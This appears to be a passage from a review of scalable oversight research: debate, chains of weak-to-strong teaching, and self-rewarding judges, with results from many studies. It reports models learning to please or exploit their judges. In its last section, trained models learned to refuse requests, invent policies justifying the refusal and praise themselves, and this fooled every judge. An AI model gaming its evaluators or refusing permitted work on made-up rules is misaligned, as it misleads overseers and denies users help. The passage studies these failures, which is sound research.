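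Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the assistant's when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

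Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. These participants could not tell which answer the AI preferred, so they could not simply defer to it, which may explain why they did better than Recchia's.

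Panels of people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence or a similar measure. Debate helped AI judges much less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, and no way of combining several AI judges helped significantly. This is a problem for bootstrapping, because after the first round the judge will often be a model.

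### Flaws that nobody can find

The honest debater in the invoice example could always tell which subtotal was false, but some arguments contain mistakes that are much harder to find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step proof of a claim that the honest debater has other reasons to think false. Every step looks plausible, and finding the mistake might take far more computation than writing the proof did. The honest debater can only say that the proof must contain a mistake, which the judge has little reason to believe. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Making both debaters more capable does not necessarily solve the problem, because the dishonest debater can write a longer proof as the honest one gets better at finding mistakes.

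Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then bet that a particular estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. The prover's reward depends on how far the estimate is from the truth in the direction of the bet. If the estimator's errors are unpredictable enough, the prover can expect to gain almost nothing. The proof puts a small limit on the prover's expected gain in each round and adds up these limits over the whole debate.

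For the 100-step proof, the estimator might give each step a 99% chance of being right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole proof is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The judge has a good reason not to accept the proof, even though nobody has found the mistake.

The same calculation would count against a sound proof of the same length if the estimator were no more confident about the proof's steps. The protocol's guarantee therefore holds only if the honest prover can find an argument that still works when the estimates are slightly off. It is unclear how many questions that matter for oversight have such arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a different debate format, so its results are not evidence for or against the proposal.

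### Critiques of critiques

If a judge cannot assess a critique, another model could criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) concludes from experiments with people and AI models that "critique of critique is easier than critique", and that this also holds at higher levels. A person could then judge at whichever level is easy enough.

But an easier judgement may also be less useful. If a critic claims that a program fails on empty input and a second critic shows that it doesn't, the judge learns that one objection was wrong, but not whether the program works. The extra level of critique helps only if it makes the final verdict more accurate.

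In most debate experiments, adding rebuttals, which are critiques of a critique, has not helped the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the successful judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.846 after the critic's opening and 0.833 after the full debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

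In an earlier experiment by Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, later rounds of debate helped a little but did not recover all the accuracy lost in the first. The judge, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, labelled answers to school science questions. Its accuracy was 67.6% without debate, 64.2% after one round, 66.2% after two and 66.7% after three.

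The best evidence for a second level comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal raised the model's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Extra levels may therefore be most useful to judges that can do little checking themselves.

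### From one round to many

A more accurate judge helps the next round only if the student trained on its labels also improves. Sang and colleagues measured both gains. When a larger Qwen model supplied background knowledge instead of arguing, the small judge's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, from 67.6% to 74.9%. A student trained on the judge's labels improved by only 2.2 points, from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining the judge's verdicts from 11 runs made the labels another 1.9 points more accurate but added just 0.3 points to the student's score.

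In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems over a long training run, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. In the debate version, another copy of the model in training criticised each solution before the judge ruled. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a copy trained on the correct answers. With the judge's own accuracy as the baseline, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.56 without the critic and 0.76 with it.

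After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic as the model learned to please the judge. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, but it stopped rising about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers don't know why. The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it soon won almost every exchange by writing at great length. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the solver brought no benefit.

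The experiment kept the same judge throughout, so the result is good evidence that debate can keep training stable under one weak overseer, but in bootstrapping the trained model would also become the next judge. A better judge gains less from the same critic, as the larger Qwen judge did, so each round would need a better critic. Larger models tend to be better critics, but Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' answers are also harder to criticise, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Widening the gap between the judge and the debaters is not a simple solution either, because debate succeeds less often as the system being overseen gets further ahead of the judge.

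## Passing labels up a chain of larger models

Unlike debate, which helps a weak judge but keeps it as the overseer, a chain replaces the overseer with a larger model at every step. Model 1, the smallest, trains on ground truth. It then labels examples for model 2, which labels examples for model 3, and so on.

The alternative is to skip the models in the middle and train the largest one directly on model 1's labels. A chain is worth using only if it beats this direct route, so most of the experiments below compare the two.

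### The first test

Burns and colleagues started by measuring how well a single step works. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The models had three kinds of task:

- Language: 22 sets of two-answer questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text.
- Chess: puzzles in which the model has to find the best move.
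- Reward modeling: predicting which of ChatGPT's responses a person would prefer.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) differed greatly between the tasks:

| Task | PGR in one step | As the gap between teacher and student widens |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises or stays level |
| Chess | Sometimes above 0.4 for small gaps, close to 0 with the smallest teachers | Falls |
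| Reward modeling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays roughly level |

The chess result is discouraging for supervising much stronger models. With the same teacher, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap, and its accuracy levelled off even though it could have learned far more from correct labels.

The team then built chains with two intermediate model sizes, replacing one large step with three small ones. In chess, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, and the largest students benefited most. In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, chains helped only slightly on language and not at all on reward modeling.

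### Why small steps might help

Burns and colleagues think the size of the gap explains the difference. In chess, knowledge transfers well over small gaps and badly over large ones, so replacing a large jump with several small steps makes sense. On language tasks and reward modeling, a large jump already works about as well as a small step, or better, so splitting it up gains nothing.

Suppose four hypothetical models would score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% if they trained on ground truth. The smallest teaches the largest, either directly or through the two in between.

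| PGR of a small step | PGR of the large jump | Direct | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 46% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 58% | 55% |

With a PGR of 0.5 for each small step, accuracy along the chain rises from 40% to 45%, then 52.5%, and finally 61%. Direct teaching reaches only 46% if the large jump has a PGR of 0.2, but it beats the chain if the large jump has a much higher PGR than the small steps.

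The middle row is a problem for the explanation because a chain can still help when a large jump works exactly as well as a small step. In that row, the chain wins by six points because its last teacher scores 52.5%, while the direct teacher scores only 40%.

However, the calculation assumes that only a teacher's accuracy matters. An intermediate model has learned from a weaker model's labels and may have picked up some of that model's mistakes. Its own labels could then be more accurate overall but no more useful to the next student. If so, a chain would do worse than calculated.

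The reward modeling result cannot show whether chaining helps. With a PGR of 0.1 throughout, the chain in this example would finish less than three points ahead, a gain that preliminary experiments could easily miss. Two larger experiments in 2026 are more informative, but their results were opposite.

### Filtering the labels between steps

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to chess with the openly available Qwen3 models. Their smallest teacher, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, even after brief training on 10,000 solved puzzles. Without that training, it often failed to produce a valid move. The chain continued through larger Qwen3 models up to one with 14 billion parameters.

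They also added a filter, which they call a trust function. When a language model writes an answer, its internal activations contain some information about whether the answer is right, even if the answer itself looks confident either way. The filter is a small neural network that reads those activations at the end of the teacher's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Using it takes four steps:

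1. Run the teacher on puzzles with known solutions and mark each of its moves right or wrong.
2. Train the filter to predict these marks from the teacher's activations.
3. Have the teacher label a large pool of other puzzles, and score each label with the filter.
4. Train the student on the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.

The teacher was wrong on more than nine puzzles in ten, but 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. However, at the teacher's level of accuracy, even a perfect filter would need roughly 700,000 puzzles to find that many correct moves.

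The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each student solved. Every student trained on 50,000 puzzles.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, unfiltered labels | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered labels | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct, filtered labels | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered labels | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

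For the largest student, a plain chain added one point. The filter alone added six, and a chain of filtered labels added another four. The filtered chain's lead over direct teaching also grew with student size, from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1.

A larger teacher accounts for part of that lead. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher from outside the chain taught the largest student directly, using filtered labels, the student solved 46.1% of the puzzles. That is two points more than with the smallest teacher, but two points less than with the chain. The 8-billion-parameter model seems to have become a better teacher by being trained in the chain.

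Weak labels beat ordinary ground-truth training, which normally sets the upper limit, mostly because the student practised on better puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had selected for direct teaching but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. The largest student then solved 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% it reached with the teacher's moves.

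The filter tends to select easier puzzles, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. When the team drew unfiltered labels with the same mix of difficulty, the largest student solved only 35.9%, less than with a random selection. The pattern is less clear at other sizes. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 36.2% with the selected puzzles and official solutions, below its score with ordinary ground truth. The team tried official solutions on the selected puzzles only for direct teaching, so nobody knows how much of the chain's further gain comes from better labels and how much from a better choice of puzzles.

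The bigger limitation is that the filter has to be trained on known answers. About 1,000 solved puzzles were enough for a usable filter, although one trained on 50,000 was much better. Each new teacher also needs its own filter, because the filter reads that model's activations. This chain therefore needs ground truth at every step, whereas a plain chain needs it only to train the first model.

That would be less of a problem if people could train the filter on questions they can answer and use it on harder ones. There is some support for this in mathematics, where a filter trained on easier competition problems selected labels on harder ones, and students taught directly with those labels got about 90% of the improvement that ground truth would have given. But both sets of problems had the same format, and a filter trained on chess was little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.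 Overseeing a superhuman system might well involve a change at least that large.

### A higher score but a worse teacher

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested chains in mathematics, using a different way of teaching. In on-policy distillation, the student doesn't copy the teacher's answers. It writes its own solution, and the teacher scores every token of it:

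score of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 10%, and the teacher would have given it 40%. The score is positive, and training makes the student more likely to write that token in the same position. If the probabilities were reversed, the score would be negative and training would make the token less likely.

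This method suits a strong student with a weak teacher because the student gets feedback on its own reasoning and doesn't have to imitate worse solutions. When the team trained a 14-billion-parameter student to imitate a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions before starting on-policy distillation, the student's best score was 19.4 points lower than with on-policy distillation alone.

The team used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes for the chains. Only the smallest received reinforcement learning with known answers. It solved 39.8% of the test problems. It then taught a larger student, the best version of that student taught the next, and so on. Some chains went through every size, and others skipped a few.

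The team ran eight chains in all. Five used the score above. The other three used a variant that compares the teacher's probability for a token with the probability the same teacher gave it before its mathematics training. The variant is meant to isolate what the teacher learned from that training. The figures are the highest percentage of test problems that each student solved at any point:

| Student | Direct, standard score | Chain, standard score | Direct, variant | Chain, variant |
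|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7 billion | 72.7 | 70.0 to 71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 14 billion | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Every chain did worse than direct teaching by the small expert, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones, even though the intermediate teachers were much better at mathematics than the expert. After learning from the expert, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 53.0% of the problems, 13 points more than the expert, but it taught the next student less well than the expert did.

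A likely reason is that a test score reflects both what a model knows from pretraining and what it has learned from mathematics training. A larger student already has plenty of general knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter student could solve about 53% of the problems before being taught, as many as its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. It lacked the skill that comes from training on mathematics, and the small expert had more of that skill to teach. Reinforcement learning had raised the expert's score by more than 20 points, while learning from the expert had raised the intermediate teacher's score by only about 14. Bao and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation that each stage passes on only part of what the expert learned.

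Another of their experiments fits this account. They stopped the reinforcement learning of a 3-billion-parameter teacher early, when it scored 66.0%, and compared it with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6%. The larger teacher had gained about 13 points from its training and the smaller one about 25. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.8% with the larger teacher and 77.5% with the smaller one. The teacher's score still matters, since the student reached 80.3% when the 3-billion-parameter teacher was fully trained and scored 73.6%. But score alone is a poor guide to how well a model will teach, and chains looked so good in the invented example because it assumed that score was enough.

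The team ran each configuration once, and most of the gaps are close to one point. The standard error of a single score is around half a point on a test of about 6,300 problems. All eight chains did worse than the direct runs they were compared with, but they are far from eight independent trials because they share some stages and the same few comparison runs. The experiment is good evidence that chains brought no substantial gain here, and weaker evidence that they did any harm.

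The scores are each student's peak accuracy during training. In some runs, accuracy rose for a while and then fell, most clearly with the smallest teacher. Wherever it fell, the teacher's score for the student's work kept rising. Students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues overfitted to weak labels in a similar way. The researchers could find each peak because they had the correct answers, which they also used to pick the best version of each student as the next teacher. An overseer without those answers would have seen only the rising score.

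### What else the student picks up

Two smaller experiments from 2024 placed one intermediate model between a weak teacher and a strong student, and measured more than overall accuracy.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worried in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* that a strong student might behave well where its teacher can check it and badly elsewhere. In their experiments, a weak model taught a stronger one to prefer the less harmful of two responses. Adding a second goal that sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm, such as being helpful, caused the student to make new mistakes about harm.

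The deception score is the share of these new mistakes made on cases the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing a case if a copy of it trained on correct labels gives the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Ideally the score would be close to zero, because the strong model should get these cases right and the weak teacher can't tell when it doesn't.

Deception scores were around 0.2 or higher in the team's first set of experiments, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest version of GPT-2. Scores rose as the gap in ability between teacher and student widened. The team then added an intermediate model when teaching Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters. This made the student more accurate and consistently lowered its deception score. The intermediate model can probably label some cases correctly that the original teacher can't,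 so fewer go unsupervised. The improvement was limited, though, and Yang and colleagues consider the problem far from solved.

The name "deception score" implies more than the score measures. It records where the student's mistakes fall, not why the student makes them. A stronger student also knows more cases that its teacher doesn't, so the score would rise somewhat by chance alone. The team found that the score grew faster than the number of such cases, so chance doesn't fully explain the increase. That still doesn't show that the student was trying to deceive anyone.

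In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), weak models taught a strong one to talk like a pirate. The task is useful because style and accuracy are easy to separate, and a good student would learn the style and ignore the mistakes. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, one weak teacher got the pirate style right but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

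Somerstep and colleagues passed labels from a weak model to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4o mini. They compared this chain with a method they call refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak teacher's answers as examples, writes its own answers in the same style, and then trains on those. GPT-4o marked the results out of 10 on two tests of 100 questions each. On the truthfulness test, averaged over four weak teachers, both methods scored 7.3 for style, but for content refinement scored 7.3 and the chain only 3.8. The researchers conclude that the intermediate model gave some protection against the teacher's mistakes but let too many through.

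They also object to how most of these experiments measure success. PGR compares a student with its teacher, so a strong student can get a high PGR and still be worse than it was before the teaching. They argue that the student should be compared with the strong model without any weak supervision.

The mathematics experiment shows how much this can matter. The 14-billion-parameter student could already solve 72.6% of the problems before any teaching, which would have been a PGR of about 0.69. Direct teaching by the small expert raised its PGR to about 0.80 and its accuracy by five percentage points, out of a possible fifteen or so. The chain's shortfall of 0.9 points is therefore significant, because it is almost a fifth of the gain from direct teaching.

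### Testing the gap explanation

If Burns and colleagues are right about the effect of the gap's size, a chain should help where direct teaching gets worse as the gap grows, and help little or not at all elsewhere. The table shows the results for the largest student in every chain in this section, to check this prediction.

| Chain | Result, compared with direct teaching | Direct teaching over larger gaps | Does the explanation fit? |
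|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Clearly better | Gets worse | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues, language | Slightly better | Gets better or stays level | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues, reward modeling | No better | Stays roughly level | Yes |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess, unfiltered | 39.1% against 38.1% | No steady trend | Partly |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess, filtered | 48.2% against 44.1% | Gets better | No |
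| Bao and colleagues, mathematics, standard score | 76.8% against 77.7% | Gets better | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues, mathematics, variant | 79.4% against 79.9% | Gets better | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, avoiding harm | More accurate, lower deception scores | Deception scores get worse | Yes |
| Somerstep and colleagues, pirate style | Somewhat better content | Not tested | Unclear |

The first three rows barely test the explanation, because it was devised to fit them. The mathematics chains are more convincing. When the small expert taught students directly, PGR under the standard score rose from about 0.55 for the 1.5-billion-parameter student to 0.80 for the largest one. The explanation predicts that chains should not help here, and they didn't. However, the rise depends on the measure, because the expert's contribution shows no steady trend as a share of what each student still had to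 learn.

In the unfiltered chess chain, the benefit of chaining apparently depended on how much direct teaching had left unlearned, and had little to do with the size of the gap. When the smallest model taught the students directly, the 4-billion-parameter student had a PGR of 0.69 and the two larger students had 0.89 and 0.94. The chain added 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and one point or less for the others.

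The filtered chain doesn't fit this explanation. Direct teaching with filtered labels worked better for larger students, so there was no weakness for small steps to repair, yet the chain helped the largest student most. The chain probably helped because the filter removes most of a teacher's mistakes before the next model can learn them and adds new information from solved puzzles at every step. In the mathematics chains, by contrast, all the new skill came from the expert at the start, and each later teacher could only pass on what it had learned.

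A better rule may therefore be that a chain helps when each new teacher can offer something the next student lacks. That could be because the original teacher was too weak to convey much, as in the first chess experiment, or because the chain keeps receiving ground truth. The rule fits the results so far, but nobody has designed a chain to test it.

None of these experiments shows where a chain would stop improving. The longest chain had only about four steps, and every step introduced a larger model that would have scored better anyway. The closest to a direct test compared mathematics chains of different lengths that ended with a student of the same size, and the extra steps made the result slightly worse.

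## Judges that learn from their own verdicts

A chain needs a larger model at every step, but a model that judges its own work can keep training for any number of rounds. In the basic version, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as self-rewarding, the model learns from the answers it scored highest. Researchers have run these loops for up to five rounds, long enough to see the gains shrink.

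### Pairs with a known loser

Some loops train only the judge. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, started with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a large set of instructions that people had written for chatbots. Nobody compared any answers by hand. Instead, the team built pairs in which one answer ought to be worse:

1. A model answers an instruction, for example a request for a week of vegetarian dinners.
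2. It changes the instruction slightly, perhaps to a week of vegetarian lunches, and answers the new version well. The result is polished but doesn't meet the original request.
3. The judge compares the two answers up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time.
4. The team keeps one explanation that ends in the expected verdict, and drops the pair if there isn't one.
5. A fresh copy of Llama trains on these explanations and becomes the judge for the next round.

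The table shows how often the judge picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and how often it agreed with people on another test, MT-Bench.

| Round | RewardBench | Gain | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4% | | 77.8% |
| 1 | 83.9% | +8.5 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 86.0% | +2.1 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | +1.5 | 78.9% |
| 4 | 87.7% | +0.2 | 77.5% |
| 5 | 88.3% | +0.6 | 78.9% |

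Another model, Mixtral, supplied the verdicts in the first round, which brought two-thirds of the total gain, so that round was not really self-training. Llama's own verdicts added 4.4 points over the next four rounds, mostly on difficult chat questions and safety. The reasoning score fell from 82.6% to 81.0% over those rounds, even though all the training instructions were reasoning tasks.

The judge's agreement with people hardly changed after the first round. There may have been little left to gain, since even GPT-4 agreed with people only 79.1% of the time.

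### Judging the judgments

Plain self-rewarding trains a model to answer better but does little to improve its judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore had Llama 3 8B answer prompts, judge its answers, and then judge those judgments.

In each round, the model writes seven answers to a question and scores each one out of five, 11 times. The answers with the best and worst average scores form a training pair. If scores are close, the shorter answer counts as better, because answers otherwise grow longer every round. The model then takes the answer whose scores varied most, compares its judgments of that answer in pairs, and picks the more accurate judgment in each pair. Training on these choices is meant to make it a better judge.

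The next table shows how often the GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. Both loops started from the same model.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Gain | Meta-rewarding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | | 25.5% | |
| 1 | 26.9% | +1.5 | 27.9% | +2.4 |
| 2 | 30.4% | +3.5 | 32.7% | +4.8 |
| 3 | 34.9% | +4.5 | 35.5% | +2.8 |
| 4 | 35.5% | +0.6 | 39.4% | +4.0 |

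Self-rewarding almost stopped improving in round four, while meta-rewarding continued to improve. But its judge had problems that these results don't show. When the model compared two of its own judgments, it at first picked the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. After two rounds, its average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

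The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the last two, they trained only the answers. Over the whole run, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on which of two answers was better rose only from 56.0% to 57.4%. Its agreement with people improved at first, but the gain didn't last.

The AlpacaEval figures also measure another AI judge's preferences, not agreement with a ground truth. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions and the same kind of judge, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

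### Newer loops

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, extended the self-taught method to images. To make a bad description of a city skyline, for instance, the model might turn 40-storey glass towers into 10-storey colonial buildings. For questions with short answers, the team treated the model's most frequent answer as the right one. An 11-billion-parameter Llama judge improved as follows:

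| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 38.3% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 49.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 53.9% |

The first two rounds raised the score on VL-RewardBench by 13.8 points, and the next two by only 1.7. Lin and colleagues saw diminishing returns after the fourth round. *LegalDrill* (2026), which trains small models in legal reasoning with help from a larger teacher, found that most of the improvement came in the first one or two of four rounds.

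Self-training can stop helping, or make a model worse, even with a perfect answer key. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models trained on their own reasoning about questions with known answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds, and a third brought no gain. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly in the first round and then got worse, probably because it could not write good enough reasoning to learn from.

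More layers of judging may not help much either. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the successors to meta-rewarding and lists biases shared across models as an unsolved problem. One study it cites found that models judging other judgments were about as biased as single judges, though modestly less prone to favour an answer because of its position.

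### The gap between judging and writing

To learn from its own verdicts, a model must be able to recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, a model writes many answers, discards those it judges to be wrong, and the researchers compare what is left with what it started with:

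gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of the approved answers are right, a gap of 15 points over the full set. If training reproduces the approved answers perfectly, accuracy will rise from 60% to 75%. But if the model approves 80% of the wrong answers too, it keeps 48 right and 32 wrong. Only 60% of the approved answers are then right, so the gap is zero and training on them won't raise accuracy.

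Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models took about as long as smaller ones. Some of the first-round improvement came from the two smaller models learning to give their answers in the required format rather than from better mathematics.

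On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Four-by-four sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models had a useful gap on them. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, while 25.8% of the solutions it approved were right. Smaller models could not check solutions reliably.

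### A judge with two answers to choose from

A judge's effect also depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 80% of the time. On the other 40, it has a misconception and gives the right answer only 20% of the time, so it is right 56% of the time overall.

The model now writes two answers to each question, and a judge picks one. On average, both answers are right for 40 questions and both are wrong for 28, so the judge's choice matters only for the remaining 32.

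Consider two possible judges. One picks the right answer in 60% of these mixed pairs, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. The other shares the model's beliefs and always picks the answer the model leans towards. It is also right in 60% of mixed pairs, because the model leans the right way on 60 questions out of 100. If the model learns to give each answer as often as the judge picked it, its accuracy changes like this:

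| Round | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 65.3% | 60.0% |

After one round, the judges look equally useful. After that, the model's accuracy keeps rising under the judge with independent errors, because that judge sometimes corrects a misconception, but it stops at 60% under the judge with shared errors. The judge with shared errors is still right in 60% of mixed pairs, but after two rounds the model almost always gives its favourite answer, so fewer than one question in 100 produces such a pair. On the 40 questions with a misconception, the model's chance of being right has fallen from 20% to less than 0.2%.

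The column for independent errors is optimistic because it assumes the judge stays equally reliable as the model improves. Song and colleagues found that a given judge helps less when the model it judges is more capable, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a mathematical model close to the case of shared errors, in which a language model scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that it would write that answer. The more likely of two answers therefore always wins, and training makes it even more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds that training a model on rewards it derives from itself strengthens its initial preferences. Performance improves at first and then collapses, although using a small training set can prevent the collapse.

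Song and colleagues saw signs of the same process on GSM8K. After self-training, models were more likely to answer a question correctly at least once when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many, probably because the loop had removed rare but correct answers that the judge didn't recognise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes this kind of plateau as saturation, in which training has reinforced nearly all the success the original model was capable of. It does not mean that training has gone wrong, and it is a good result for a developer who wants a reliable model. But it is a problem for bootstrapping, because the next overseer needs abilities the last one didn't have.

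### How often judges share mistakes

A model that judges its own answers will inevitably make some of the same mistakes in judging as in answering. Using a different model as the judge should help, but often less than one might hope.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap between pairs of models. Two accurate models will agree on most questions by chance, so the measure counts only the extra agreement:

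similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The team's full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

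Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. They consistently gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B to be right 67% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

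*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how shared errors inflate scores. When a weaker model gives a wrong answer that the judge would also give, the judge marks it as correct. Each judge in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

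Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and its cause is unclear. If it holds more widely, judges in later rounds of bootstrapping would be better but would offer less independent information.

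### Training against a judge that doesn't change

Some loops keep the judge fixed and train only the model that writes the answers. This prevents the judge from drifting, but gives the model time to find the judge's weaknesses. At first, higher scores usually mean better answers. Later, the model can often gain more by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and the score continues to rise while quality falls. In the mathematics chains, for example, the teacher's score kept rising after the student's accuracy had peaked.

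Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges. Some small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

When models trained against the judges that didn't reason, the small judge's scores rose as usual while the large model's scores started to fall. Training against the reasoning judges raised both scores, but when the team read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that justified the refusal, and praise their own decision. One of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

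The trick worked on the small judge, the large one and GPT-4.1, so comparing the judges' scores would not have revealed it. Ordinary tests of judges also would not have shown the difference between the trained judges that reasoned and those that didn't, because the ones that reasoned were only a little better on a fixed set of answers.

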